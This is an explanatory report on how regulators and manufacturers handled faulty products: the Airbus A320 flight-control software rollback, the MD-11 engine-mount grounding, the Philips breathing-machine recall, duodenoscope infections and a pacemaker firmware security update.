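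Regulators took four weeks after the incident to issue the directives, which was not especially quick. During that time, on 11 November, a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years, according to SIDC. Airlines were still using L104. The directives cite only the JetBlue event, which suggests that the flaw seldom caused trouble. But a solar storm exposes many aircraft at once, so a fault of this kind could in principle affect several on the same day.

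The directives applied to the whole A320 family, which also includes the A319 and A321, but required work only on aircraft with L104 in certain configurations. In the United States, that was about 550 of 2,007 aircraft, by the FAA's count. Airlines could keep flying the rest, provided they didn't convert them to an affected configuration. Airbus (2025) put the number of potentially affected aircraft worldwide at around 6,000.

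In *Airbus says most of its 6,000 A320 jets modified after software issue*, Kamel (2025) described the A320 action as the biggest emergency recall in Airbus's history, while ch-aviation stressed that the aircraft types had not been grounded. Both descriptions are fair, because the type as a whole kept flying but each affected aircraft was grounded until it met a condition for returning to service, which took about three hours.

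### Back to the old software

Mechanics first read the part numbers of both ELACs, which showed whether the aircraft had L104. If the computers and the aircraft could accept a software upload, mechanics loaded L103+ onto one computer, checked its part number again, and repeated the process on the other. If not, they replaced both computers with two that already ran L103+. The "new hardware" in news reports was therefore an existing kind of computer running the older software, so it needed no design work, though airlines still had to obtain the units.

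The number of aircraft that needed the swap is uncertain, and the directives and Airbus's public statements don't settle it. Industry sources told CTV News that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only the earlier software, which would leave roughly 2,000 needing the swap. Unnamed sources gave Fortune (2025) a figure of about 1,000.

The upload took a few hours at most and mechanics could do it between flights, so the disruption was smaller than the headline number suggested, even on a busy holiday weekend. US airlines largely avoided major trouble, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, but the Colombian airline Avianca suspended reservations through 8 December, Air Data News reported. The ITA Airways jet carrying Pope Leo XIV on his first foreign trip also had to wait for its modification.

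By 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify. It gave no date for finishing them. Avianca's decision to stop taking bookings for more than a week suggests that it, at least, did not expect the disruption to end quickly.

### Why rollback worked

Airbus could go back to L103+, an earlier version that had already been in service, because it had concluded that only L104 had the vulnerability. Without that finding, a rollback would have been risky, since the older software might have had the same flaw. Any software maker that keeps its old versions can attempt a rollback, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

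Airlines also had maintenance records of what each aircraft was running. Airbus identified the affected aircraft by model and modification number, so airlines could use those records to find them before any inspection. They then checked the part number on each computer to confirm the records.

Finally, mechanics had to verify the change on both computers before the aircraft flew again. Airlines had a week after the work to report it to Airbus. The later deadline for the report was sensible because safety depended on the check, and the report only helped Airbus keep count.

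The rollback removed a newly discovered danger, but it also removed a safety improvement. L104 was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Giving up that protection was probably the right decision, given that the A320 had flown for decades without L104, but it made the old software a poor permanent solution. In July 2026, after a two-week public consultation, EASA replaced the emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which accepted later ELAC versions without the flaw and told airlines to update the affected aircraft's flight manuals.

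Some aircraft cannot return to an older version of their software. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines had avoided Boeing's newest flight management software for years because of its glitches, and stayed with a version nearly a decade old. In October 2026 the FAA reviewed a bug in the newer software that can appear when pilots abandon a landing. It found no safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. If the FAA had found a risk, airlines flying older MAXs could have kept the older software, but Boeing would probably have had to write a new repair for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which rely on the newest versions.

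### The MD-11, grounded without a repair

Airlines had no quick remedy for the MD-11, an old three-engine jet that mostly carries cargo. In November 2025 an engine tore off a UPS MD-11 during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground. On 8 November the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected and corrected them by a method it approved. The terms were almost the same as for the MAX 9, but the FAA did not approve a method until six months later.

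The FAA knew which aircraft were at risk and roughly where the fault lay, in the mount that holds the engine to the wing, but it had no reliable way to tell a safe mount from a dangerous one. The suspect bearings sit so deep that mechanics must remove the engine to inspect them properly. According to Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged they hadn't realised that a failed bearing could break the lugs holding the engine on. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to extend the inspection interval from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so the original schedule would have required a thorough inspection before the crash.

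Because past inspections had been discredited, the FAA wanted more than another inspection of the same parts. Airlines had to replace a structural component before an MD-11 could fly, as FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reported, and must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s in May 2026, after a grounding that could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*.

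Regulators can sometimes avoid a long grounding even when no repair is ready, if they know which conditions cause the danger. From 14 December 2026, the FAA will bar more than 220 US-registered Airbus A220s from taking off in dense freezing fog, which could make their engines stall, while the engine maker Pratt & Whitney validates a fix. Under this restriction, the aircraft can still fly in other weather (Miller, 2026, *FAA bars Delta, JetBlue and Breeze Airbus A220 jets from taking off*). Regulators could not restrict the MD-11 in this way because its engine mounts bear a load on every flight.

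## The Philips breathing machine recall

In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because foam inside them could crumble or give off chemicals into the air patients breathed. The FDA counts 15 million affected devices worldwide, and Philips needed years to repair or replace them. Airlines could usually fly another aircraft in place of a grounded MD-11 or 737 MAX, but many patients had only one breathing machine and no quick way of getting another. In the meantime, doctors and patients had to judge whether a suspect machine was better than none.

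### How the FDA classifies a recall

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of 3,934 device recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. The FDA identified it in nearly all the rest. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. Each recall must also have a strategy, usually written by the manufacturer, that sets out whom to notify, how to notify them, and whether the public needs a warning.

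FDA staff then carry out a health hazard evaluation, which considers the seriousness of the danger and any past injuries, and use it to put the recall in one of three classes. Class I covers faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and has included heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, and serious harm that is only a remote possibility. Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a wrong expiry date on a package. The FDA also sorts devices into three classes by risk, but in that system Class III is the most dangerous.

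Of the recalls that GAO examined, 88% were Class II and 9% were Class I. The class indicates how dangerous the problem is but doesn't require the manufacturer to do anything. The FDA can also be slow to assign it, taking an average of 32 business days for Class I recalls in 2024.

### The three orders

If a manufacturer does too little, the FDA can issue three kinds of order under section 518 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

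| Order | What the FDA must find |
|---|---|
| Notify users and health professionals | An unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, which notification is needed to eliminate and which no other part of the Act offers a more practicable way to eliminate |
| Repair, replace or refund | The same kind of risk; notification alone would not be enough; reasonable grounds to believe that the device was badly designed or made by the standards of its time, and that other people's careless use or maintenance did not cause the risk |
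| Recall | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |

According to GAO, the FDA has forced only four recalls since Congress gave it the power in 1990, the last of them in 1992. The products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The power could have applied to many more devices, because the legal test is almost the same as the definition of a Class I recall, and there were 350 of those in the five years GAO studied. But manufacturers nearly always act before the FDA has to order them to, and FDA officials told GAO that the procedure, which includes a preliminary order and a hearing, takes a lot of time and staff. The repair order is in one way even harder to issue, because the FDA needs grounds for blaming the manufacturer's design or workmanship.

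### What Philips knew about the foam

The recall covered three kinds of machine. A CPAP (continuous positive airway pressure) machine blows a steady stream of air through a mask to hold the throat open in people with sleep apnoea, whose airway collapses while they sleep. A BiPAP machine works similarly but uses a higher pressure for breathing in than for breathing out. A ventilator assists or takes over breathing, and some patients can't live without one.

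All of the recalled machines contained polyester-based polyurethane foam to deaden noise and vibration. The foam could break down into black particles that patients might inhale or swallow, and it could release chemicals. Heat, humidity and ozone cleaners made the breakdown worse. In its recall notice, Philips (2021) listed headache, irritation, breathing problems and "possible toxic and carcinogenic effects".

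Further tests that Philips described in July 2021 were fairly reassuring. According to guidance from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, most of the particles were too big to get deep into the lungs. The foam gave off two worrying chemicals, but one was undetectable after a day and the other tapered off over the first days of use. But Philips ran the chemical test for a week on new machines, so it is weak evidence about foam that has spent years in a warm bedroom.

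Philips had received complaints well before the recall. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* says that between 2011 and April 2021 Philips sent the agency 30 reports that the company linked to foam breakdown, none of which involved an injury. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* recounts that about 1,300 customers complained to the company in 2020 alone, and that 11 patients needed treatment for symptoms such as headache, cough and sinus infection. Philips presented this as a complaint rate of 0.03%, but later acknowledged that users might not notice the particles or report them. The news organisation ProPublica and its partners found that Philips had received thousands more complaints before the recall without notifying the FDA.

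The reporting rules made this possible. The 10-day deadline starts when a manufacturer begins a recall, so it doesn't apply to a company that is still deciding whether to begin one. A separate rule requires a report when a device may have caused death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A company that considered crumbling foam a nuisance could argue that most complaints about it fell outside that rule.

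Philips told the FDA and its shareholders about the problem in April 2021 and issued the recall on 14 June. Shareholders later asked a Dutch court for an inquiry into whether executives had responded too late. The court refused, according to Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026).

### Stop or continue?

Someone on a life-sustaining ventilator could die if it stopped, whereas any cancer from the foam would probably take years to appear, so keeping them on the machine was an easy choice. The decision was harder for the much larger group with sleep apnoea, who could survive a night without treatment but might suffer from months without it.

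AASM lists fewer heart problems, falls, workplace accidents and episodes of drowsy driving among the possible benefits of treatment. Mazzotti, Waitman and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Airway Pressure, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Risk in Older Adults*, studied 888,835 older Americans with sleep apnoea and found lower death rates among those who started positive airway pressure therapy. Some of that difference may be because healthier or more careful people are more likely to start treatment, so we can't use the study to estimate how many deaths a pause would cause, but it makes the risk of stopping hard to dismiss. A lorry driver with severe apnoea faced a far greater risk from a pause than someone with a mild case who worked at home.

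Philips's original notice told ventilator users not to stop or change their treatment before talking to a doctor, but it told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines and ask a doctor or equipment supplier about alternatives. Those with no alternative could ask a doctor whether the benefit of continuing to use the machine outweighed the risk.

FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021), issued on 30 June, told CPAP and BiPAP users to talk to a health care provider first, rather than repeating the instruction to stop. The options included stopping, switching to an unaffected machine, continuing with the recalled one, and trying another treatment, such as a mouthpiece worn at night. FDA's later *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* added that stopping might be riskier than continuing for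 some patients.

Other authorities were more inclined towards continued use. Health Canada told patients to consult someone before stopping because the benefits might outweigh the risks "for many users". Health Canada also rated the hazard type II, one grade below the FDA's Class I, according to a position statement by the Canadian Thoracic Society, Canadian Sleep Society and Canadian Society of Respiratory Therapists. But the US hospital group Bon Secours told its patients it was "unable to advise ongoing use" and left the decision to them. Philips had changed its advice to match the FDA's by 16 November 2021, five months after the recall began.

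Philips recommended that ventilator users fit a bacterial filter to catch particles, but the FDA said the company hadn't shown that this reduced the risk. The FDA added that filters wouldn't stop the chemicals and could restrict airflow. Both Philips and the FDA advised against adding filters to CPAP and BiPAP machines.

The FDA's advice was better than Philips's original advice, because the right answer depended on the patient. But it relied on patients being able to reach a doctor. Raman Malhotra, then AASM's president, told Medical Xpress (2021) that his sleep centre was getting more than 100 calls a day about the recall, and that he was getting 10 to 20 himself.

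### What patients did

ProPublica reported that doctors who answered a survey said one in four of their apnoea patients had stopped using their machines.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, warned on 2 July 2021 that suddenly stopping use of the machines could harm patients immediately. *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a study of 368 patients at Austin Health, a hospital network in Melbourne. In the six months after the warning, 76% of them used their machines less, and average use fell from 5.6 to 4.2 hours a night. These patients had received their machines through a programme for people on low incomes, and none could afford to buy or hire a replacement.

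The study covered one centre and compared patients only with their own earlier behaviour, so the recall may not explain the whole fall. Average use stayed above four hours, the usual threshold for effective treatment, and few patients stopped treatment completely. Those who cut back tended to have milder apnoea, while those with more severe apnoea were more likely to increase their use, which is roughly what a doctor might have recommended. Still, most patients reduced a treatment that the regulator had urged them to keep using. The researchers blamed alarmist media coverage and the difficulty of seeing a doctor during the pandemic.

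### Too few replacements

In September 2021 Philips said it would finish the repairs and replacements in about 12 months. It was then producing 55,000 repair kits and replacement machines a week and hoped to reach 80,000, Medical Xpress reported. That schedule was optimistic even for the roughly 5 million devices cited in the Veterans Health Administration case study, which would take more than a year at 80,000 a week. The 15 million that the FDA later counted would take about three and a half years, though some of those machines were no longer in use.

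Rival manufacturers couldn't replace the recalled machines quickly. The FDA listed CPAP and BiPAP machines as in shortage until July 2023, two years after the recall. Patients also had to register with Philips to get a replacement, and by late July 2021 the company estimated that only about half of the affected US machines in regular use had been registered. Some people who registered had to wait because they no longer had an equipment supplier who could confirm their prescription.

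Philips at first had no good way to give machines to the neediest patients first. Doctors and patient groups told the FDA that first come, first served could leave people at serious risk, and the agency passed this concern on to Philips. By March 2022 patients could submit medical details to ask for priority, and those who didn't kept their place by date of registration. This was a sensible way to distribute scarce machines, but it came nine months into the recall.

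Philips's progress in repairing and replacing the machines was also hard to track. Until April 2023, its website listed a total of 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits". The FDA said that this included kits Philips had sent to its own repair centres, and that considerably fewer machines had reached US patients.

### Faults in the repaired machines

Philips replaced the old foam with silicone foam, and the FDA accepted the plan partly because of the company's test results. Inspectors who visited a Philips factory in Pennsylvania later in 2021 learned that the silicone foam had failed a chemical safety test in a similar machine sold abroad. The FDA asked for independent tests but told patients to keep using their repaired machines in the meantime. The inspectors also found that Philips had wrongly used the old type of foam in some Trilogy Evo ventilators, which the original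 recall did not cover.

Some of the repaired machines also had problems. In late 2022 Philips reported that the silicone foam in some repaired ventilators could come loose and block the air inlet, and that others still contained bits of the old foam. In April 2023 the FDA announced that some repaired CPAP and BiPAP machines had incorrect or duplicate serial numbers. These machines could deliver the wrong patient's prescription or no treatment. A separate FDA notice describes programming errors that a supplier introduced during repairs, with three reported injuries.

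These faults meant that some patients who had waited a long time for a repair got a machine with a new and possibly more immediate danger, because a blocked air inlet on a ventilator can hurt someone much sooner than foam particles can. The faults affected only some of the repaired machines, though, and they don't show that patients would have been better off with the old foam.

### From a notification order to a consent decree

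On 10 March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify users, suppliers and health professionals of the recall, because it judged the company's earlier efforts inadequate. The recall had been hampered because Philips sold the machines through suppliers and didn't know who many of the patients were. The order therefore required Philips to get patients' contact details from its suppliers and write to each patient within 30 days, or get proof that the supplier had done so. Philips also had to give doctors access to its test results, since the FDA considered the information on its website too vague for them to weigh the risks.

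On 2 May the FDA proposed the second kind of order, which would have made Philips submit a plan to repair, replace or refund machines made after November 2015. Philips did not come under such a requirement until 9 April 2024, when a federal court entered a consent decree, a court order to which the company agrees. The decree requires Philips to carry out a recovery plan agreed with the FDA, which gives patients a new or repaired machine or, for certain devices, the option of a partial refund.

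The decree also bars Philips, with limited exceptions, from making or selling new CPAP and BiPAP machines at several plants in Pennsylvania and California until it meets certain requirements. Philips must hire one independent expert to review its tests of the silicone foam and another to inspect its other sleep and respiratory plants. Darroch (2026) reported in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* that in late 2026 the company agreed in principle to pay €288 million to settle a case brought by the US justice department.

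The FDA never used its power to force a recall, and it was probably right not to. The procedure begins with an order telling health professionals to stop using the device, which would have been terrible advice for ventilator patients. The Act also excludes devices that individuals own from mandatory recalls, and most of these machines were in people's homes. Philips had already agreed to a recall. Patients lacked working machines and clear information, and a recall order would have supplied neither. The notification order did help inform patients, so the nine-month delay in issuing it was the more serious failing.

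### Did the foam cause cancer?

The best evidence so far suggests that the recalled machines didn't raise users' risk of cancer, at least over the period studied. Kendzerska, Pendharkar and colleagues (2024), in *Association between a recalled positive airway pressure device and incident cancer*, used Ontario health records to follow 231,692 adults who began treatment between 2012 and 2018. About a quarter had received a machine that Philips later recalled. The rest had other manufacturers' machines, and were a good comparison group because they were also being treated for breathing problems.

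Before adjustment, the cancer rate was 78.8 per 10,000 person-years among users of Philips machines and 74.0 among users of other machines. The two groups differed somewhat, mainly in where they lived. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the rate among Philips users was 0.97 times the rate among the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.06. A large increase in overall cancer risk is therefore unlikely, though a rise of a few per cent is still possible.

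Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reported that two smaller studies also found no link with cancer. One was a French study of 4,447 regular users, and the other was an earlier Canadian study of 6,903 patients. The French researchers looked at lung cancer separately and found no link, but with only 52 cases they could have missed a substantial effect.

The Ontario researchers followed patients for a median of 6.3 years, which may be too short for slow-growing cancers. Other illnesses have received less attention than cancer. *There Was Something in the Air* (Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey, 2025) describes a patient whose lung disease cleared up after they stopped using a recalled machine. A single case can't prove that the foam caused the disease, but it is a reason to study lung disease as carefully as cancer.

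From April 2021 to September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, including 561 in which somebody connected a death with it. The FDA warns that such reports usually can't establish cause. Many people who use these machines are old or ill, and some would have died in those years whatever machine they used. At the cancer rate that Kendzerska and colleagues found among users of other brands, 5 million patients would develop about 37,000 cancers a year even if the foam caused none. After a widely publicised recall, some of those patients and their families would suspect the machine.

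The 30 reports from the decade before the recall are just as poor a guide, because patients, doctors and Philips had all underreported problems. The count rose from 30 in ten years to 116,000 in two and a half, which a change in the foam can't plausibly explain. Publicity and pressure on Philips to report probably account for most of the increase.

The later evidence does not make the recall a mistake. Nobody had the cancer studies in 2021, and Philips had sold millions of machines that could blow debris into people's lungs. The evidence is a stronger argument against the original advice to stop using CPAP and BiPAP machines. That advice exposed patients to a known risk to avoid one that researchers have so far failed to find.

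### The 2025 audit

GAO's audit, which two senators requested after the Philips recall, found that the FDA still struggles to supervise ongoing recalls. Officials said staff shortages often kept them from reading manufacturers' progress reports and visiting hospitals or suppliers to check that a recall was working. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing the work, but missed that target for 74% of the recalls it closed. Leaving a recall open can also harm patients, who may avoid a device that is now safe. The FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring.

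The FDA has become quicker at warning the public. In November 2024 it began a trial of early alerts for some devices, and GAO describes one that went out three business days after the recall began. The FDA's first alert about the Philips machines came 16 days after the company's notice.

GAO also reported that when the FDA thinks a manufacturer is running a voluntary recall badly, the agency can recommend changes to the recall strategy but can't require them. In some cases, officials wanted a company to contact patients directly, but the company thought telling doctors was enough. The FDA dealt with this problem at Philips by issuing a notification order. It first had to find an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, so it may not be able to do the same in milder cases.

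GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees the FDA, work out how many recall staff the agency needs and consider whether to ask Congress for power over voluntary recall strategies. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second. FDA officials cautioned that without more staff they might not be able to use any new powers.

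## Medical devices left in use because removal was riskier

During the Philips recall, the FDA told patients that stopping treatment might be riskier for some of them than using a suspect machine. The agency has sometimes taken a similar view of a whole product. From 2015 it left medical scopes called duodenoscopes in hospitals, although they were spreading dangerous infections, because doctors had no equally good substitute. In 2017 it advised against removing pacemakers that a hacker could in principle reprogram, because replacing them would have meant surgery for hundreds of thousands of people.

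### A scope that hospitals couldn't reliably clean

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a light and camera that a doctor threads through the mouth and stomach into the top of the small intestine. Doctors use it for a procedure called ERCP, which they perform more than 500,000 times a year in the US. FDA's *Design of Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography (ERCP) Duodenoscopes May Impede Effective Cleaning* (2015) describes ERCP as the least invasive way to drain bile and pancreatic ducts blocked by tumours or gallstones.

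Hospitals clean and reuse each scope. A small moving part at the tip, called the elevator, steers instruments into the ducts. It has microscopic crevices that a brush may not reach, so fluid from one patient can stay there through disinfection and infect the next, even when staff follow the cleaning instructions. Some of the bacteria spread this way resisted several antibiotics.

By the end of 2014, the FDA had received 75 reports covering about 135 US patients. Senate investigators later counted at least 195 patients between 2012 and February 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). In one outbreak at a UCLA hospital, seven patients caught infections and three of them died.

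If doctors performed about 1.5 million ERCPs in those three years, 195 infections is roughly one per 7,700 procedures. The true rate was probably higher. *Investigation of possible transmission of a susceptible microorganism through a contaminated duodenoscope* explains that ERCP can also cause infections with a patient's own bacteria, so doctors easily mistake an infection from the scope for an ordinary complication.

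### Why the FDA left the scopes in use

The FDA warned hospitals about the design on 19 February 2015, but said that for most patients the benefits of ERCP outweighed the risk of infection. It soon had to defend the more awkward decision to leave one model, the TJF-Q180V, in use. Olympus, the leading manufacturer, was selling that model without FDA clearance, so the agency had an obvious legal reason to act against it.

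FDA's *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes* (2015) gave two reasons for leaving the Olympus model in use despite its missing clearance. Removing it could leave too few scopes to meet demand. The infections had also involved scopes from all three manufacturers, with no evidence that the missing clearance had contributed, so moving patients to a rival's scope might have exposed them to the same danger. The shortage argument was plausible, given Olympus's share of the market, but the notice did not estimate how many scopes would have remained.

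The endoscopists' society ASGE (2019) argued for keeping the scopes in use because ERCP spares patients more harmful surgical and radiological procedures. Its members have an interest in the procedure, but the argument is sound. Many ERCP patients are seriously ill and can't wait years for a better scope.

### Extra cleaning, then new designs

While duodenoscopes stayed in use, the FDA told staff to brush the elevator by hand, raising and lowering it to reach both sides, even if a machine did the rest of the cleaning. Hospitals were to take any suspect scope out of service until tests found it free of pathogens. In August 2015 the agency suggested that hospitals also test scopes for bacteria, sterilise them with gas, treat them with a liquid sterilant, or disinfect them twice. These steps were optional, and gas sterilisers were scarce and often incompatible with the scopes. FDA's *Supplemental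 Measures to Enhance Duodenoscope Reprocessing* (2015) acknowledged that hospitals still couldn't eliminate the risk.

The FDA also ordered the manufacturers to measure how often scopes stayed contaminated after cleaning. The agency's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022) reports that between 4.1% and 6.6% of samples, depending on the model, contained the kinds of bacteria most often associated with disease. If those rates held nationwide, doctors were using scopes with these bacteria in about 20,000 to 33,000 procedures a year. Either contamination seldom led to infection or hospitals missed most infections.

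Staff also often had trouble understanding and following the cleaning instructions. The FDA's precautions had the same weakness as the FAA's 2018 directive on the 737 MAX. Both relied on people to perform a difficult task correctly and left the design unchanged.

Manufacturers eventually changed the design. In September 2017 the FDA cleared a Pentax scope with a disposable cap, which gave cleaners better access to the tip, and it later cleared single-use scopes. In August 2019 it recommended a gradual move to scopes with disposable parts, because fully withdrawing the old ones was "not feasible at this time" (FDA, 2019). By April 2022 manufacturers had stopped selling the old designs, and the agency told hospitals to finish replacing them. Olympus offered free replacements for one model. In the final results for a new Fujifilm scope, 1.1% of samples contained the worrying bacteria.

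The new designs had a fault too, as their caps or tips sometimes fell off during procedures. By April 2020, manufacturers had reported ten malfunctions worldwide, but the FDA knew of no injuries, according to an update to its earlier notice (FDA, 2019).

### Did the FDA take too long?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, alerted the FDA in autumn 2013 to a possible link between duodenoscopes and resistant infections, according to the FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*. The FDA did not warn hospitals for another 17 months. The consumer group Public Citizen, citing the Senate investigation, says at least 68 patients in seven US hospitals caught resistant infections during that time.

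Poor information was part of the problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why it took years for the FDA to warn about infections* (2016), FDA staff lost a report of a 2012 outbreak in Pennsylvania, and when they searched their database in 2013, they found only one of the five outbreak reports manufacturers had sent. None of the at least 16 affected US hospitals had properly filed the required federal report. Senate investigators also found that Olympus had understated the number of infected patients in some reports and tried to blame hospitals' cleaning. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency was already working on the investigators' recommendations, including a better system for spotting safety problems.

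The critics are right that the shortage of scopes didn't justify delaying the warning, even though it was a reason to keep using them. An earlier warning would have let hospitals test their scopes and let patients weigh the risk while the scopes stayed in use.

The complaint that the replacement took too long is harder to judge. The FDA recommended switching to disposable-cap scopes nearly two years after it cleared the first one, but that one model could hardly have supplied the whole country, and Pentax later withdrew it. The slow testing is harder to defend. The FDA ordered the contamination studies in October 2015, and in March 2018 it sent warning letters to all three manufacturers for failing to provide enough data. The FDA therefore defended the scopes for years without knowing how often they stayed contaminated.

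### A pacemaker that a hacker could reprogram

In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report on security weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's devices. St. Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Abbott then bought St. Jude, and in August 2017 it released new firmware, the software built into a device, for about 465,000 pacemakers implanted in US patients. The pacemaker flaw was not known to have hurt anyone.

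ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity team for industrial systems, describes the weaknesses. The pacemakers communicate by radio, and an attacker could bypass the check on who was sending commands and change the device's settings. Repeated "wake-up" signals could also drain the battery. Either attack required considerable skill and had to be carried out close to the patient. Researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack but had not released the code.

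Abbott called its action a voluntary recall (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*), but patients kept their pacemakers. A doctor or technician held a wand over the implant and installed new firmware in about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a back-up mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute.

### What the update itself could break

Abbott (2017) gave doctors failure rates from its earlier firmware updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they give these expected totals:

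| Failure | Published rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| The update doesn't finish and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

Updating everyone would therefore have disabled about 14 pacemakers to protect against an attack that nobody was known to have carried out. The figure of 14 is rough, because Abbott may have extrapolated the 0.003% rate from very few failures. At that rate, it would have needed more than 300,000 earlier updates to see even ten.

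Fourteen failures wouldn't necessarily mean 14 deaths, since each would happen in front of a doctor or technician, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. The absence of known attacks is also weaker evidence than a low rate of mechanical failure, because published instructions can make attacks much easier overnight but don't make worn parts fail more often. The update was reasonable protection but not urgent enough to rush everyone into a clinic.

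*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. That is reassuring about common problems but provides little evidence about complete failure, which at Abbott's rate would occur only once in about 33,000 updates.

### Why patients and doctors chose the timing

The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. Replacing one requires surgery, which can cause bleeding or infection. If surgery seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, replacing all the pacemakers would have seriously harmed 465 people. Patients would also have remained exposed to the flaw while they waited for replacements and surgery.

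The FDA recommended that doctors and patients discuss the update at the next regular visit and decide together whether it was worthwhile. This made sense because the danger of a failed update varied between patients. Someone whose heart can't keep an adequate rhythm without a pacemaker could be in serious trouble within moments of a failure. Abbott's medical advisers suggested updating such patients where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device. They also told doctors to consider the pacemaker's age. A patient due for a replacement soon could reasonably wait, since pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the new firmware.

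Spreading the updates over months also gave doctors a chance to find any unexpected fault in the new firmware before it reached every patient.

### The FDA's list of factors

FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) explains how the agency weighs decisions like these. The FDA issued this guidance in December 2016, after its first decisions on duodenoscopes and eight months before the pacemaker update. Staff assess the benefits, then the risks, and then circumstances such as the available remedies and the manufacturer's record. Applied to the two cases, the main factors look like this:

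| Factor | Duodenoscopes | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size of benefit | Often life-saving treatment | Treatment for a slow or absent heartbeat |
| Likelihood and duration of benefit | High for suitable patients, though it varies with their illness | High, for as long as the device works |
| Medical necessity | The alternatives are more harmful procedures | Another pacemaker would do, but requires surgery |
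| Severity of harm | Deaths from resistant infections | Possibly fatal, but no known injuries |
| Likelihood of harm | Low per procedure, across 500,000 a year | Unknown; an attack takes skill and proximity |
| Duration of exposure | Years, until hospitals replace the scopes | Until the patient has the update or a new device |
| Uncertainty | Hospitals miss or fail to report infections | Nobody can predict an attacker's behaviour |
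| Mitigation | Extra cleaning, which helps only partly | New firmware, with a small risk of failure |
| Detectability | Staff can't see contamination and must test for it | Doctors can identify affected models |
| Failure mode | Crevices in the design | Weak security in the design |
| Scope | All three manufacturers | Certain models from one manufacturer |
| Effect on patients of removal | Delayed or more dangerous treatment | Unnecessary surgery |
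| Violations and compliance history | An uncleared model and misleading reports from Olympus | St. Jude had disputed the reported weaknesses |

The FDA also considers how patients feel about the benefits and risks, whether they want to keep access to the device, and any benefits or risks to caregivers and medical staff. In the pacemaker case, it left much of this judgment to individual patients and their doctors. For diagnostic devices, it considers the harm from false results.

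In one of the guidance's simplified examples, a manufacturer removes a batch of pregnancy tests that gives too many false positives, because shops sell plenty of accurate tests. In another, a radiation machine treats aggressive cancers 80% more effectively than its rivals but is more likely than expected to damage healthy tissue in an identifiable group of patients. The FDA lets hospitals keep using it, with a warning about that group.

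Under the guidance, the FDA is generally more likely to leave a faulty device available if the benefit is high, the risk is low and patients have no suitable alternative, and more likely to restrict it if the benefit is low and the risk is high. The pacemakers fit the first case fairly well. The duodenoscopes are harder to place because their benefit was high but the infections could kill, and the guidance has no general rule for a device with both high benefit and high risk. It also assigns no weights to the factors and isn't legally binding, so two officials could reach different decisions using the same list.

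The FDA acknowledges that the balance of risks can change as doctors gain experience and alternatives appear. It changed for duodenoscopes once manufacturers could supply enough scopes with disposable parts. It could have changed for the pacemakers within a day if someone had published working attack code.

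## Software recalls of Tesla and Waymo cars

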